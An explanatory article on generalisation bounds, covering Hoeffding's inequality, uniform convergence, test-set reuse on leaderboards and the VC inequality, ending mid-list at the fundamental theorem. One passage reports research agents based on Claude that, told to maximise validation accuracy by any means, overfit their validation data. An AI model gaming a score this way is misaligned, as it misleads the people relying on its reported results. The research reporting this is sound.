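# Uniform convergence, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity: when training error can be trusted

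## What a generalisation guarantee says and assumes

Generalisation, in machine learning, is how well a trained model performs on data not used to train it. Developers can measure a model's error on the finite set of examples it was trained on, but they care about its error on examples nobody has collected yet. A generalisation guarantee, or generalisation bound, is a theorem that limits how far the model's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. Statistical learning theory, the field that proves such theorems, developed in the 1960s from work on pattern recognition. Its standard tools are uniform convergence, the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity.

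### The set-up

Suppose a clinic wants a program that sorts photographs of moles into malignant and benign. Its staff collect n photographs, say 10,000, and a pathologist labels each one to form the training sample S. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in the standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, model such a sample as n independent draws from a probability distribution D over pairs of photograph and label. D reflects everything that affects which pairs the clinic sees, including the patients, the camera, the lighting, and how often a mole of a given appearance is malignant. It allows moles that look identical to have different labels. The clinic doesn't know D and can learn about it only from the sample.

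A predictor h is any rule that takes a photograph and returns a label. A loss function scores the rule on one example. The simplest, the 0–1 loss, is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The true risk L(h) is the expected loss on a fresh example from D, so under the 0–1 loss it is the probability that h mislabels the next photograph. The empirical risk L̂(h), also called the training error, is the average loss over the n examples in S. A predictor that mislabels 800 of the 10,000 photographs has L̂(h) = 0.08. The generalisation gap is L(h) − L̂(h). The staff can compute L̂(h) exactly, but they want to know L(h).

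Training means choosing a predictor from a set called the hypothesis class H. For a neural network of fixed design, each setting of the weights gives one member of H. Most of the theory concerns empirical risk minimisation (ERM), a procedure that returns a member of H with the lowest training error. Large networks are not trained by exact ERM, but it is the simplest case to analyse.

### One predictor, fixed before the data

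In an easier case, another hospital sends the clinic a finished predictor h before the staff have taken any photographs. The 10,000 photographs then serve as a test set. Their losses are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with expected value L(h). So L̂(h) is the average of n independent draws with mean L(h), and it estimates L(h) much as the share of heads in n tosses estimates the bias of a coin.

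The law of large numbers implies that such an average converges to its expected value as n grows, but gives no figure for the discrepancy at n = 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, does:

P( |L̂(h) − L(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Here ε is the largest discrepancy one will tolerate, and P is the probability over the random draw of the sample, with h fixed. The factor 2 is there because the average loss on the sample can be either lower or higher than the expected loss. The inequality requires losses between 0 and 1; for losses between a and b, the exponent becomes −2nε²/(b − a)².

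It is usually handier to fix the probability of failure, δ, and solve for ε. Setting 2 exp(−2nε²) equal to δ gives

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin of error √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) is about 0.014. If the hospital's predictor mislabels 8% of the clinic's photographs, the staff can be 95% confident that its true risk is between 6.6% and 9.4%.

That confidence is a property of the sampling procedure. If many clinics each drew 10,000 photographs from D, at most one in twenty would get a sample error more than 0.0136 away from the true error, and no clinic could tell from its own sample whether it was one of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of a newcomer to an island where 70% of the papayas are tasty, who happens to try only bad ones.

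The number of photographs needed grows much faster as ε shrinks than as δ shrinks. With the same number of photographs, cutting δ from one in twenty to one in a million only widens ε from 0.014 to 0.027, because the bound depends on δ through a logarithm. Halving ε takes four times as many photographs, and reaching ε = 0.001 at δ = 0.05 takes about 1.84 million.

The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, on D or on the inner workings of h. A bound of 0.014 holds equally for a network with a billion weights and for a rule that uses only a mole's diameter, provided the predictor was fixed beforehand. Hsu notes in the lecture slides *Generalization theory* that the argument breaks down for the output of ERM, because that predictor depends on the examples used to score it. The usual remedy is to prove uniform convergence, meaning that, with probability at least 1 − δ, training error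 and true risk are within ε of each other for every member of H at once. The bound then covers whichever member the training procedure returns.

### Two sources of error

A low generalisation gap does not make a predictor good. Write h* for the member of H with the lowest true risk and ĥ for the one that ERM returns. The final risk splits into two parts:

L(ĥ) = L(h*) + ( L(ĥ) − L(h*) )

The term L(h*) is the approximation error, the lowest error possible when the choice is restricted to H. The difference in brackets is the estimation error, which comes from choosing a rule using a finite sample. Suppose H contains only rules that call a mole malignant when its diameter and darkness both fall within certain ranges. If the best such rule errs on 12% of new photographs and ERM finds one that errs on 15%, the approximation error is 0.12 and the estimation error is 0.03. More training photographs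 can reduce the estimation error, but reducing the approximation error requires a richer class. Some of the approximation error may remain with any class if identical photographs can carry different labels.

Uniform convergence controls the estimation error. Suppose every member of H has a training error within ε of its true risk. Then L(ĥ) is at most L̂(ĥ) + ε. ERM chose ĥ for its low training error, so L̂(ĥ) is at most L̂(h*). And L̂(h*) is at most L(h*) + ε. Chaining the three gives

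L(ĥ) ≤ L(h*) + 2ε

so the estimation error is at most 2ε. No similar argument limits the approximation error, and a class of useless predictors can have an excellent generalisation bound. The bound does at least help to expose such a class. If ERM reaches a training error of only 0.12 and ε is 0.02, then no member of H has a true risk below 0.10, and it is time to change the class.

Letting H contain every possible predictor would remove the approximation error, but H has to be restricted before seeing the data. For binary labels, this follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove. For any learning algorithm and any sample size n smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution D on which some predictor has zero risk, yet with probability at least 1/7 the algorithm returns one with risk at least 1/8. The proof spreads D evenly over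 2n inputs and considers every way of labelling them. A sample of n reveals the labels of at most half the inputs, and for each of the others both labels fit the sample equally well. Averaged over all the labellings, any guess on those other inputs is wrong half the time. A larger H can lower the approximation error but may raise the estimation error.

In practice, a training algorithm may add further error by failing to find the minimiser. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) credits the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis with cleanly separating these matters into approximation, estimation and computation, whereas earlier writers had various arguments for why particular machines learn.

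### Origins

The oldest uniform convergence result, proved by Valery Glivenko and Francesco Paolo Cantelli in 1933, concerns the fraction of a sample of real numbers that falls below a threshold. For any single threshold, this fraction converges to the true probability by the law of large numbers. Glivenko and Cantelli proved that the largest discrepancy over all thresholds also goes to zero, with probability one. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971), Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the thresholds with an arbitrary class of events. They noted that uniform convergence can fail even in very simple examples, gave conditions under which it holds, and recovered Glivenko's theorem as a special case. Results about events also apply to predictors, because "h mislabels this photograph" is an event and its relative frequency in the sample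 is the training error of h.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had drafted these results by July 1966 and announced them in a three-page note in 1968. Learning machines were then a popular subject at their institute in Moscow. Bottou points out that in the note's introduction they call a uniform law of large numbers "necessary in the construction of learning algorithms".

Leslie Valiant, who came to the subject from the theory of computation, asked in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) which classes of logical rules a machine can learn from examples in a feasible number of steps, whatever the distribution of the examples. His criterion allows the procedure to fail with small probability and, when it succeeds, allows the learned rule to miss a small fraction of the cases it should accept. This became known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, where δ bounds the probability of failure and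 ε bounds the learned rule's error. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues used the Soviet work to determine which classes are learnable in roughly Valiant's sense if computing time is ignored.

### What the assumptions exclude

Many results in this tradition are called distribution-free because they hold for every distribution D. However, the error must be measured under the same D that generated the training examples. Blumer and colleagues build this requirement into their definition of error, which is the probability of a wrong answer under the distribution that generated the training examples.

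Suppose the predictor mislabels every mole of one unusual type and 2% of all others. At the original clinic, where that type makes up 0.5% of cases, the predictor's true risk is about 2.5%. At a specialist clinic where the type makes up 30% of cases, the true risk is about 31%. The guarantee proved at the original clinic still holds for that clinic, but neither Hoeffding's inequality nor uniform convergence limits how much the risk can rise when the distribution changes, and a larger training sample from the old distribution does not help.

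Violations of independence are harder to notice. If the 10,000 photographs come from 100 patients, with 100 pictures each, they are not 10,000 independent draws. In the worst case, the predictor is right on all of a patient's pictures or wrong on all of them, and the sample is no more informative than 100 independent draws. Hoeffding's inequality with n = 100 gives ε = 0.136, ten times the value for n = 10,000.

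The inequality also requires a bounded loss. If a program predicts a baby's birth weight from ultrasound measurements and is scored by squared error, its loss has no upper limit, and any sample of reasonable size can miss rare large errors. Suppose the loss is zero except on one input in a million, where it is 1,000,000. The true risk is 1, but about 99% of samples of size 10,000 contain no such input and have an empirical risk of zero. Capping the loss restores the inequality, though only for the capped loss.

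Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average risk over D. A predictor with a true risk of at most 9.4% could still fail on every patient in a group that makes up 5% of cases. In general, if a group has probability p under D, a bound r on the overall risk limits the risk within the group only to r/p, which is vacuous once p is below r. For a predictor fixed in advance, testing on the group separately can give a tighter bound, but the sample is smaller. A 5% group supplies about 500 of the 10,000 photographs, which gives an ε of 0.061.

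Valiant illustrates the same limit with an urn of marbles of S different types. Whatever the proportions of the types, a sample of 2 × 100 × (S + ln 100) marbles has a probability above 99% of including types that together make up all but 1% of the urn. For ten types, that is about 2,900 marbles. The remaining 1% belong to types too scarce to turn up in the sample. Likewise, a kind of mole with a frequency of one in 100,000 is absent from a sample of 10,000 about nine times in ten, and misclassifying it every time adds only 0.00001 to a predictor's true risk.

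## Why training error misleads when the data chose the predictor

Suppose 1,000 predictors each guess at random on the same 20 yes-or-no examples. Each has a true risk of 0.5 and about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right, so the chance that at least one does is about 99.7%. ERM returns the top scorer, which would then have a training error of 0.20 or lower but still be wrong on half of all new examples. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each guesser taken alone, but its bound doesn't apply to one chosen by looking at the scores.

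A separate test set gives no protection if we also use it to choose the predictor. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes a statistician who keeps drawing random predictors that fit the training data until one does well on the test set. That predictor's outputs on all other inputs are still random guesses. With 20 yes-or-no test examples, it takes about 170 draws on average to find a predictor with at least 16 right, and about a million to find one with all 20 right.

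### Each predictor separately, or all at once

Kloft (2013), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Learning Theory*, warns against confusing pointwise convergence (for each x separately) with uniform convergence (for all x at once), and illustrates the difference with the function xⁿ for x from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For any fixed x, xⁿ shrinks to zero as n grows, so it converges pointwise. It falls below 0.01 at n = 44 when x is 0.9, and at n = 4,603 when x is 0.999. But at any given n, some x closer to 1 still gives a value above 0.99, so the convergence is not uniform.

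For learning, imagine that examples arrive one after another without end, and fix a tolerance ε. Pointwise convergence means:

for every h in H there is an n₀ such that |L̂(h) − L(h)| ≤ ε whenever n ≥ n₀

Uniform convergence swaps the order:

there is an n₀ such that |L̂(h) − L(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H whenever n ≥ n₀

In the pointwise version, n₀ can depend on h, so an infinite class may have no single n₀ that works for every h. Only the uniform version covers whichever h the training procedure returns.

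Training error and true risk can be far apart for a class H of predictors that only memorise. Let the inputs be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the correct label always be 1. For each finite set A of numbers, H contains a predictor that outputs 1 on A and 0 everywhere else. A new input lands in a given finite set with probability zero, so every predictor in H has a true risk of 1. If someone fixes A before drawing the sample, the n training inputs also miss A with probability one, so the training error equals the true risk.

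ERM, however, can choose A to be the set of training inputs. That predictor has training error 0 and true risk 1, the largest possible gap, whether there are ten training examples or ten billion.

The two definitions explain this. A predictor that has memorised m points can be right on at most m training examples, so its training error is at least 1 − m/n, which is within ε of 1 once n reaches m/ε. For m = 500 and ε = 0.01, that is 50,000 examples. Every predictor in H therefore has its own n₀, but because m has no upper limit, no single n₀ works for all of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a spam filter that also memorises. It stores every message the user has marked as spam and discards new messages that match one of them, so it catches all the old spam but misses a copy with one word changed.

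Every member of the memorising class is equally bad, so ERM does no worse here than the best predictor available, and only the training error is misleading. Learning can also fail if H contains the predictor that always answers 1. That predictor has zero training error and zero true risk, but the memoriser also has zero training error, so ERM may return either.

Hoeffding's inequality does not rule this out, even though it requires the same n for every predictor, because the misleading samples differ between predictors. For each predictor, those samples have total probability at most δ. In the memorising class that probability is zero for each predictor, yet every sample misleads about some predictor.

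### Adding up the chances of failure

When H is finite, there is a simple way to control all the misleading samples together. The union bound is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Summing Hoeffding's limit of 2 exp(−2nε²) over the |H| members of the class gives

P( some h in H has |L̂(h) − L(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2|H| exp(−2nε²)

and setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives

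ε = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) )

Suppose the clinic chooses among a million rules for sorting moles. With n = 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.030, compared with 0.014 for a single rule fixed in advance. The margin of error only about doubles because |H| enters the bound through a logarithm. At ε = 0.03, each tenfold increase in the size of the class requires about 1,280 more photographs. The bound holds for whichever rule the staff choose, whether or not they use ERM.

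For the 1,000 guessers and 20 examples, the same formula gives ε = 0.51, so a training error of 0.20 is compatible with any true risk up to 0.71, including the actual 0.5. Reducing ε to 0.05 for that class would take about 2,120 examples.

The formula also applies to models with numerical parameters, since computers store numbers with finite precision. A model with p parameters of 32 bits each has at most 2^(32p) settings, so ln|H| is at most about 22p. With 10,000 examples, ε is 0.33 for 100 parameters but above 1 for 1,000 parameters, which makes the bound vacuous.

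How much the union bound overstates the risk depends on how similar the predictors are. For independent guessers it is nearly exact. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 gets 18 or more right is 18.2%, and the sum of the individual chances is 20.1%. But two rules that call a mole malignant above 6.00 and 6.01 millimetres will agree on almost every photograph, so a sample that misleads about one will mislead about the other, and the union bound counts that sample twice. For the infinite class of all diameter thresholds the sum is infinite, even though the class carries little risk of overfitting, which one can show by counting the distinct ways it can label the sample. The predictors also don't all need the same share of δ, and the bounds that work best for large trained models are based on unequal shares fixed in advance.

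### Which direction of the gap matters

The excess risk of ERM's choice ĥ over the best predictor h* in the class splits into three parts:

L(ĥ) − L(h*) = [L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ)] + [L̂(ĥ) − L̂(h*)] + [L̂(h*) − L(h*)]

The middle bracket is at most zero, and under uniform convergence each outer bracket is at most ε, so their sum is at most 2ε, as before. With a million rules and 10,000 photographs, the rule that ERM picks is at most 0.06 worse than the best one, with 95% confidence. If training stops short of the lowest training error, the shortfall is added to this limit.

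Of the two outer brackets, only L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ) needs the inequality L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ ε to hold for every h in H, because ĥ depends on the data and could be any member of H. For L̂(h*) − L(h*), Hoeffding's inequality for one predictor is enough, because D and H determine h* before anyone draws a sample. The lecture slides *Uniform Convergence* prove the result in this form. If each part gets half of δ, the million rules contribute 0.030 and h* contributes 0.014, so the bound on the excess risk falls from 0.059 to 0.043.

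Two-sided uniform convergence requires the largest value of |L(h) − L̂(h)| over the class to go to zero. The one-sided version requires this only of the positive part of the largest L(h) − L̂(h), so it rules out training errors that are much too low. Training errors that are much too high are harmless unless h* has one, because ERM does not choose those predictors.

Reversing the memorising class shows how the one-sided and two-sided conditions differ. Suppose the correct label is still always 1, but each predictor answers 0 on some finite set and 1 elsewhere. Every predictor now has a true risk of 0. For any sample, some predictor in the class gets every training example wrong, so the two-sided gap is 1 at every n. The one-sided condition still holds, because no training error can be lower than a true risk of 0, and ERM returns a predictor that is right on practically every input. For a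 finite class, the two conditions give nearly the same bound. The one-sided version replaces ln(2|H|/δ) with ln(|H|/δ), which lowers ε from 0.0296 to 0.0290 for the million rules.

### Choosing models on a held-out set

Developers usually train several models with different hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the size of a network, and keep the one with the lowest error on a validation set, a set of examples held out of training. They are supposed to use a separate test set only once, to measure the final model's error. Picking the best of k finished models on a validation set is ERM over a class with k members. If the developers fix 1,000 models before looking at any validation scores, 10,000 validation examples give ε = 0.023.

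In practice, researchers look at the scores and then design the next model. This makes the reuse adaptive, because the list of models is no longer fixed before the data are seen. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards that shows how severe the consequences can be. An attacker submits 1,000 random guessers to be scored on a test set of 10,000 yes-or-no labels. The best of them will score about 51.6%. The attacker then inverts every guesser that scored below half and submits the majority vote of all 1,000. Each is now right slightly more than half the time on this particular test set, and the vote combines these small advantages. It scores about 60%, while its accuracy on new data is still 50%.

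The margin of 0.023 doesn't cover the discrepancy because the vote was not among the 1,000 predictors on the list. The scores could have led to any of 2^1000 votes, and a union bound over all of them gives ε = 0.19, which does cover it. So a union bound can hold under adaptive choice if it includes every predictor that the feedback could have produced.

In this attack the inflation depends on k/n, so the test set must grow in proportion to the number of submissions. An organiser who adds random noise to the scores can support quadratically more submissions (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019, *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*). Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far. The required test set then grows only with ln k, as it does for models fixed in advance. They tried it on 1,785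 submissions to a machine learning contest on Kaggle and got rankings very close to the original ones.

### What happens to real benchmarks

Researchers have tuned image classifiers against the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet benchmarks for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Sampling error on the new ImageNet set is only about one point, so either the models had adapted to the old test images or the new images were harder.

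The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new test sets. If adaptation had caused the drops, they should have lost the most, since their designers had the longest history of scores to learn from. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues also nearly recovered the original ImageNet accuracies by including only the easiest of their candidate images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, which amounts to a change in D.

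Kaggle allows a cleaner comparison, because its organisers split one collection of examples into a public part, which entrants can query repeatedly, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the public and private rankings across 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes one exception, a contest to detect Higgs bosons in which the team in first place on the public leaderboard fell to eighth on the private one after semi-automatically adjusting its parameters to raise its public score.

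Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they drew 30 random hyperparameter settings, then compared the test accuracy of the setting that did best on the validation set with that of the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a much smaller language dataset. For 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the average inflation was less than the variation between runs.

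When every model was tuned on the test set, the only changes in the rankings were two swaps between neighbours that were statistically indistinguishable. When only one model was tuned on the test set, it overtook at least one rival in 18 of 40 cases. The 30 settings were drawn at random, so these results are evidence about picking the best of a fixed list. A search guided by earlier scores could distort the rankings more.

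Choosing a worse predictor is a bigger problem than getting an inflated score. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) examines seven published collections of tuning runs, checking whether each search's final setting did worse on test data than one it had earlier preferred. In about 60% of runs, it did not. In about 10%, the final setting was worse than the one the search started from. These shares exclude the many runs in which tuning barely improved test performance.

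### Why reuse does so little harm, and where it might do more

There are several possible explanations for the gap between the majority-vote attack and the Kaggle record. Mania and colleagues argue that real models agree on most test examples, so the samples that make their test errors misleading overlap. A union bound that treats those samples as separate therefore overstates the chance that some model's test error is misleading. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements behave as if they were using the Ladder. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, consider how briefly a successful model can be described, given what an expert already knows. If a few words are enough, few models could have resulted from the search, and the union bound over them is small.

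Research agents built on language models allow a test of that last idea, because a new agent remembers nothing of an earlier agent's search. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Claude search for good models on eight datasets, using a validation set. They then gave a new agent the training data and a description of the earlier agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). At 38 of 41 points in the searches, the new agent matched the original to within 5% or beat it.

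They also ran searches in which the only feedback was whether a model had beaten the best so far. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, only about 14 million sequences of answers can lead to the seventh improvement. A union bound over those sequences, with 5,000 validation examples, gives a margin of 4.7 points, and a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's can halve it. On five classification tasks, the gaps between performance on validation data and on fresh data were between 0.0 and 1.9 points.

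The same agents could overfit badly. When the researchers let them read the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. In all 38 cases, descriptions of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce the advantage. Automated search can also go wrong less obviously. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that GEPA, a program that revises the software around a language-model agent, made strong gains on one set of tasks but helped only weakly or did harm on new ones, though the new tasks may also differ in kind.

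The Ladder explanation assumes a single score. Many language model benchmarks report results on several tasks, and users weight the tasks differently, so there are many ways for a model to be the best. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that the test set needs to grow only like ln k when the number of criteria is fixed, but must grow like √k once the number of criteria is of order ln k, the same rate as when every adaptive submission receives an accurate score.

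They also attacked four real benchmarks with a version of the majority vote, making 2,048 submissions to one and 32,768 to each of the others. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the attacker came first on the reused examples but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. When it showed task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had dominated, this happened in 95% of trials. Ordinary developers do not submit thousands of random combinations, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal work causes the same problem.

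Selection can also be hidden. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4, and found that a few companies could publish only their best result. How much this inflates a score depends on how similar the variants are. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that picking the best of 27 related variants requires the same extra margin in score as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the similarity assumed. They also checked 394 claims on the separate Open LLM Leaderboard that a model is better than the one ranked just below it. In 391 cases, the difference in scores was too small to support the claim, even with no hidden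 selection.

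## Bounding an infinite class by counting its labellings: the VC bound

The union bound gives no finite answer for an infinite class such as the diameter thresholds. But on any sample, many of those rules assign identical labels. If ten moles have different diameters, the threshold can fall in only eleven places among them, so infinitely many rules produce just eleven labellings of the ten moles. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that the union bound needs to cover only the labellings.

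The growth function Π(n) of a class H is the largest number of different labellings that its members can produce on n inputs, over all choices of the n inputs. For diameter thresholds, Π(n) = n + 1. With two possible labels, Π(n) cannot exceed 2ⁿ or the number of predictors in H.

We can't simply replace |H| with Π(n) in the earlier bound, for two reasons. First, two predictors that agree on all n training inputs have the same training error but may have very different true risks, as the memoriser and the rule that always answers 1 do. Second, the relevant labellings depend on the sample, whereas the union bound applies to a list of events fixed before the draw. The proof avoids both problems by comparing the training error with the error on a second sample instead of the true risk. The version below, including its constants, follows Ghoshdastidar's lecture notes *Statistical Foundations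 of Learning* (2019).

### A second sample in place of the true risk

Let S′ be n more independent draws from D. Nobody has to collect them, since S′ exists only in the proof. Write L̂′(h) for the average loss of h on S′. Then, whenever nε² is at least 2 ln 4,

P( some h in H has |L̂(h) − L(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2 P( some h in H has |L̂(h) − L̂′(h)| > ε/2 )

To see why, suppose S is misleading about at least one predictor, and pick one such predictor, h_S. Because h_S depends on S but not on S′, Hoeffding's inequality for a single predictor applies to its error on S′. The probability that L̂′(h_S) is more than ε/2 away from L(h_S) is at most 2 exp(−nε²/2), which is at most 1/2 under the stated condition. So, given a misleading S, L̂′(h_S) is within ε/2 of the true risk with probability at least 1/2. Since L̂(h_S) is more than ε away from the true risk, the two sample errors then differ by more than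 ε/2. The probability that S is misleading is therefore at most twice the probability that the two sample errors differ by more than ε/2 for some predictor. The final bound holds even without the condition on nε², because it is above 1 whenever the condition fails.

### Random swaps

We pair the first example of S with the first of S′, the second with the second, and so on. For each pair, we toss a fair coin and swap the two examples if it lands heads. All 2n examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so the swaps do not change the probability that some predictor has errors on the two samples that differ by more than ε/2. We can therefore draw the 2n examples, hold them fixed, and treat only the coins as random.

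With the 2n examples fixed, L̂(h) − L̂′(h) depends on h only through the labels h gives those 2n inputs. There are therefore at most Π(2n) labellings to consider, however large H is, and the list of labellings does not depend on the coins.

Take one of these labellings. A pair contributes nothing to the difference if the predictor is right on both examples or wrong on both. If it is right on only one, the pair contributes +1/n or −1/n, depending on the coin. Suppose a predictor is right on all 100 examples in S and wrong on all 100 in S′. Its gap between the two samples is 1 before the swaps, but for the gap to be 1 afterwards all 100 coins must land the same way, which has probability 2⁻⁹⁹. In general, the difference is an average of n independent terms between −1 and 1 with mean zero, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its size exceeds ε/2 to 2 exp(−nε²/8). A union bound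 over the labellings multiplies this by Π(2n), and the second-sample argument doubles it:

P( some h in H has |L̂(h) − L(h)| > ε ) ≤ 4 Π(2n) exp(−nε²/8)

This is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) inequality. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives

ε = √( 8 (ln Π(2n) + ln(4/δ)) / n )

For the diameter thresholds with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Π(2n) is 20,001 and ε is 0.107. The class that memorises finite sets can produce every labelling of every finite set of points, so Π(2n) is 2²ⁿ and the bound is above 1 at every n. No bound below 1 is possible for this class, since it always contains a predictor with a gap of 1.

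### Shattering, VC dimension and Sauer's lemma

The inequality is useful only if ln Π(2n) grows more slowly than n, which depends on the VC dimension of the class. A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. Diameter thresholds can shatter one mole but not two, because no threshold labels the smaller mole malignant and the larger one benign, so d = 1. A class with VC dimension d must shatter at least one set of d points, but it may fail to shatter many others of that size.

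By definition, Π(n) equals 2ⁿ up to n = d and is smaller than 2ⁿ beyond. Nothing in the definition seems to stop Π(n) from being 2ⁿ − 1 for every larger n, as Kim notes in the slides *Statistical Learning Theory*, and the VC inequality would then be useless. Sauer's lemma rules this out. Writing C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i points out of n, it states that for n ≥ d ≥ 1

Π(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) ≤ (en/d)^d

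So the growth function switches from exponential to polynomial growth. Norbert Sauer proved the lemma to solve a problem posed by Paul Erdős, and Saharon Shelah and Micha Perles independently proved it for use in mathematical logic.

We prove the first inequality by induction on n. If d = 0, all predictors agree on every point, so there is only one labelling. If n = 1 and d is at least 1, there are at most two labellings, and the bound is C(1, 0) + C(1, 1) = 2. Now assume that the inequality holds for n − 1 points and every VC dimension. Take any n points and set one of them, x, aside. Let A be the number of labellings that H produces on the other n − 1 points, and let B be the number of these labellings for which H can give x either label. The total number of labellings on all n points is A + B.

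By assumption, A is at most C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, d). The labellings counted in B cannot shatter any d of the n − 1 points, because H would then shatter d + 1 points, those d and x. They therefore form a class of VC dimension at most d − 1, so B is at most C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, d−1). Since C(n−1, i) + C(n−1, i−1) = C(n, i), the two sums add up to the one in the lemma.

For the second inequality, we multiply each C(n, i) by (n/d)^(d−i), which is at least 1. The sum becomes (n/d)^d times the sum of C(n, i)(d/n)^i. By the binomial theorem, the latter sum is at most (1 + d/n)ⁿ, which is at most e^d.

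Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a slightly stronger result, which explains the binomial sum. The number of labellings H produces on a set of n points is at most the number of subsets that H shatters, including the empty one. H shatters no subset with more than d points, so it shatters at most C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d) subsets. For example, thresholds produce four labellings on three moles of different sizes and shatter four subsets, namely the empty set and each mole on its own.

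### The bound in numbers

Suppose the clinic uses a linear rule, which adds up ten measurements of a mole with adjustable weights and compares the total with an adjustable cut-off. This class has VC dimension 11. The number of conceivable labellings of 20,000 moles has more than 6,000 digits, but by Sauer's lemma the class can produce at most about 4 × 10⁴⁰ of them. Substituting the lemma into the VC inequality gives

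ε = √( 8 (d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) / n )

With d = 11 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap between training error and true risk is about 0.28 at n = 10,000 and about 0.034 at n = 1,000,000. Below about 525 examples it exceeds 1 and gives no information. At 95% confidence, a linear rule with a training error of 8% on the clinic's 10,000 photographs has a true risk of at most 36%, whereas testing it on 10,000 fresh photographs would estimate its risk to within 1.4 percentage points.

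The VC bound is loose enough that a cruder method can give a smaller ε. For eleven parameters of 32 bits each, the ordinary union bound over all 2³⁵² settings gives ε = 0.11 at n = 10,000. Its count is far larger than Sauer's, but its exponent is −2nε², while the VC inequality has −nε²/8 and so needs 16 times as many examples for the same count. A factor of 4 comes from using a gap of only ε/2 between the two samples, and the other factor of 4 comes from the paired differences, which range from −1 to 1, while a loss ranges from 0 to 1.

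The bound is loose for other reasons too. The growth function counts labellings on the worst possible set of 2n points, which D may never produce. Hoeffding's inequality allows for every pair to contribute, although about nine pairs in ten contribute zero when a predictor is right 95% of the time. The union bound treats labellings that differ on one mole out of 20,000 as if they were unrelated. Kim instead bounds the average size of the worst gap and adds a margin for its variation, but the result is much the same, 0.29 at n = 10,000.

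Chaining deals with the overlap between similar labellings. It groups them into clusters, then into finer clusters, and at each level bounds only the small differences that remain. Michel Talagrand used it in 1994 to remove the logarithm of n altogether, as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues recount in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026).

This improves the rate but has not so far improved the numerical bounds. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants, in which ERM comes within ε of the best predictor in the class once n reaches 2¹⁶(d + ln(2/δ))/ε². For d = 11, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that is about 96 million examples. The VC inequality requires about 447,000, even with its logarithmic factor.

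### The fundamental theorem

Say that an algorithm learns H if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size n, the same for every distribution D, at which the algorithm returns a predictor within ε of the best in H with probability at least 1 − δ. For binary classification with the 0–1 loss, the fundamental theorem of statistical learning makes four statements equivalent:

- H has finite VC dimension.
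- H has uniform convergence, at a rate that does not depend on D.
- Every ERM rule learns H.
- Some algorithm learns H.

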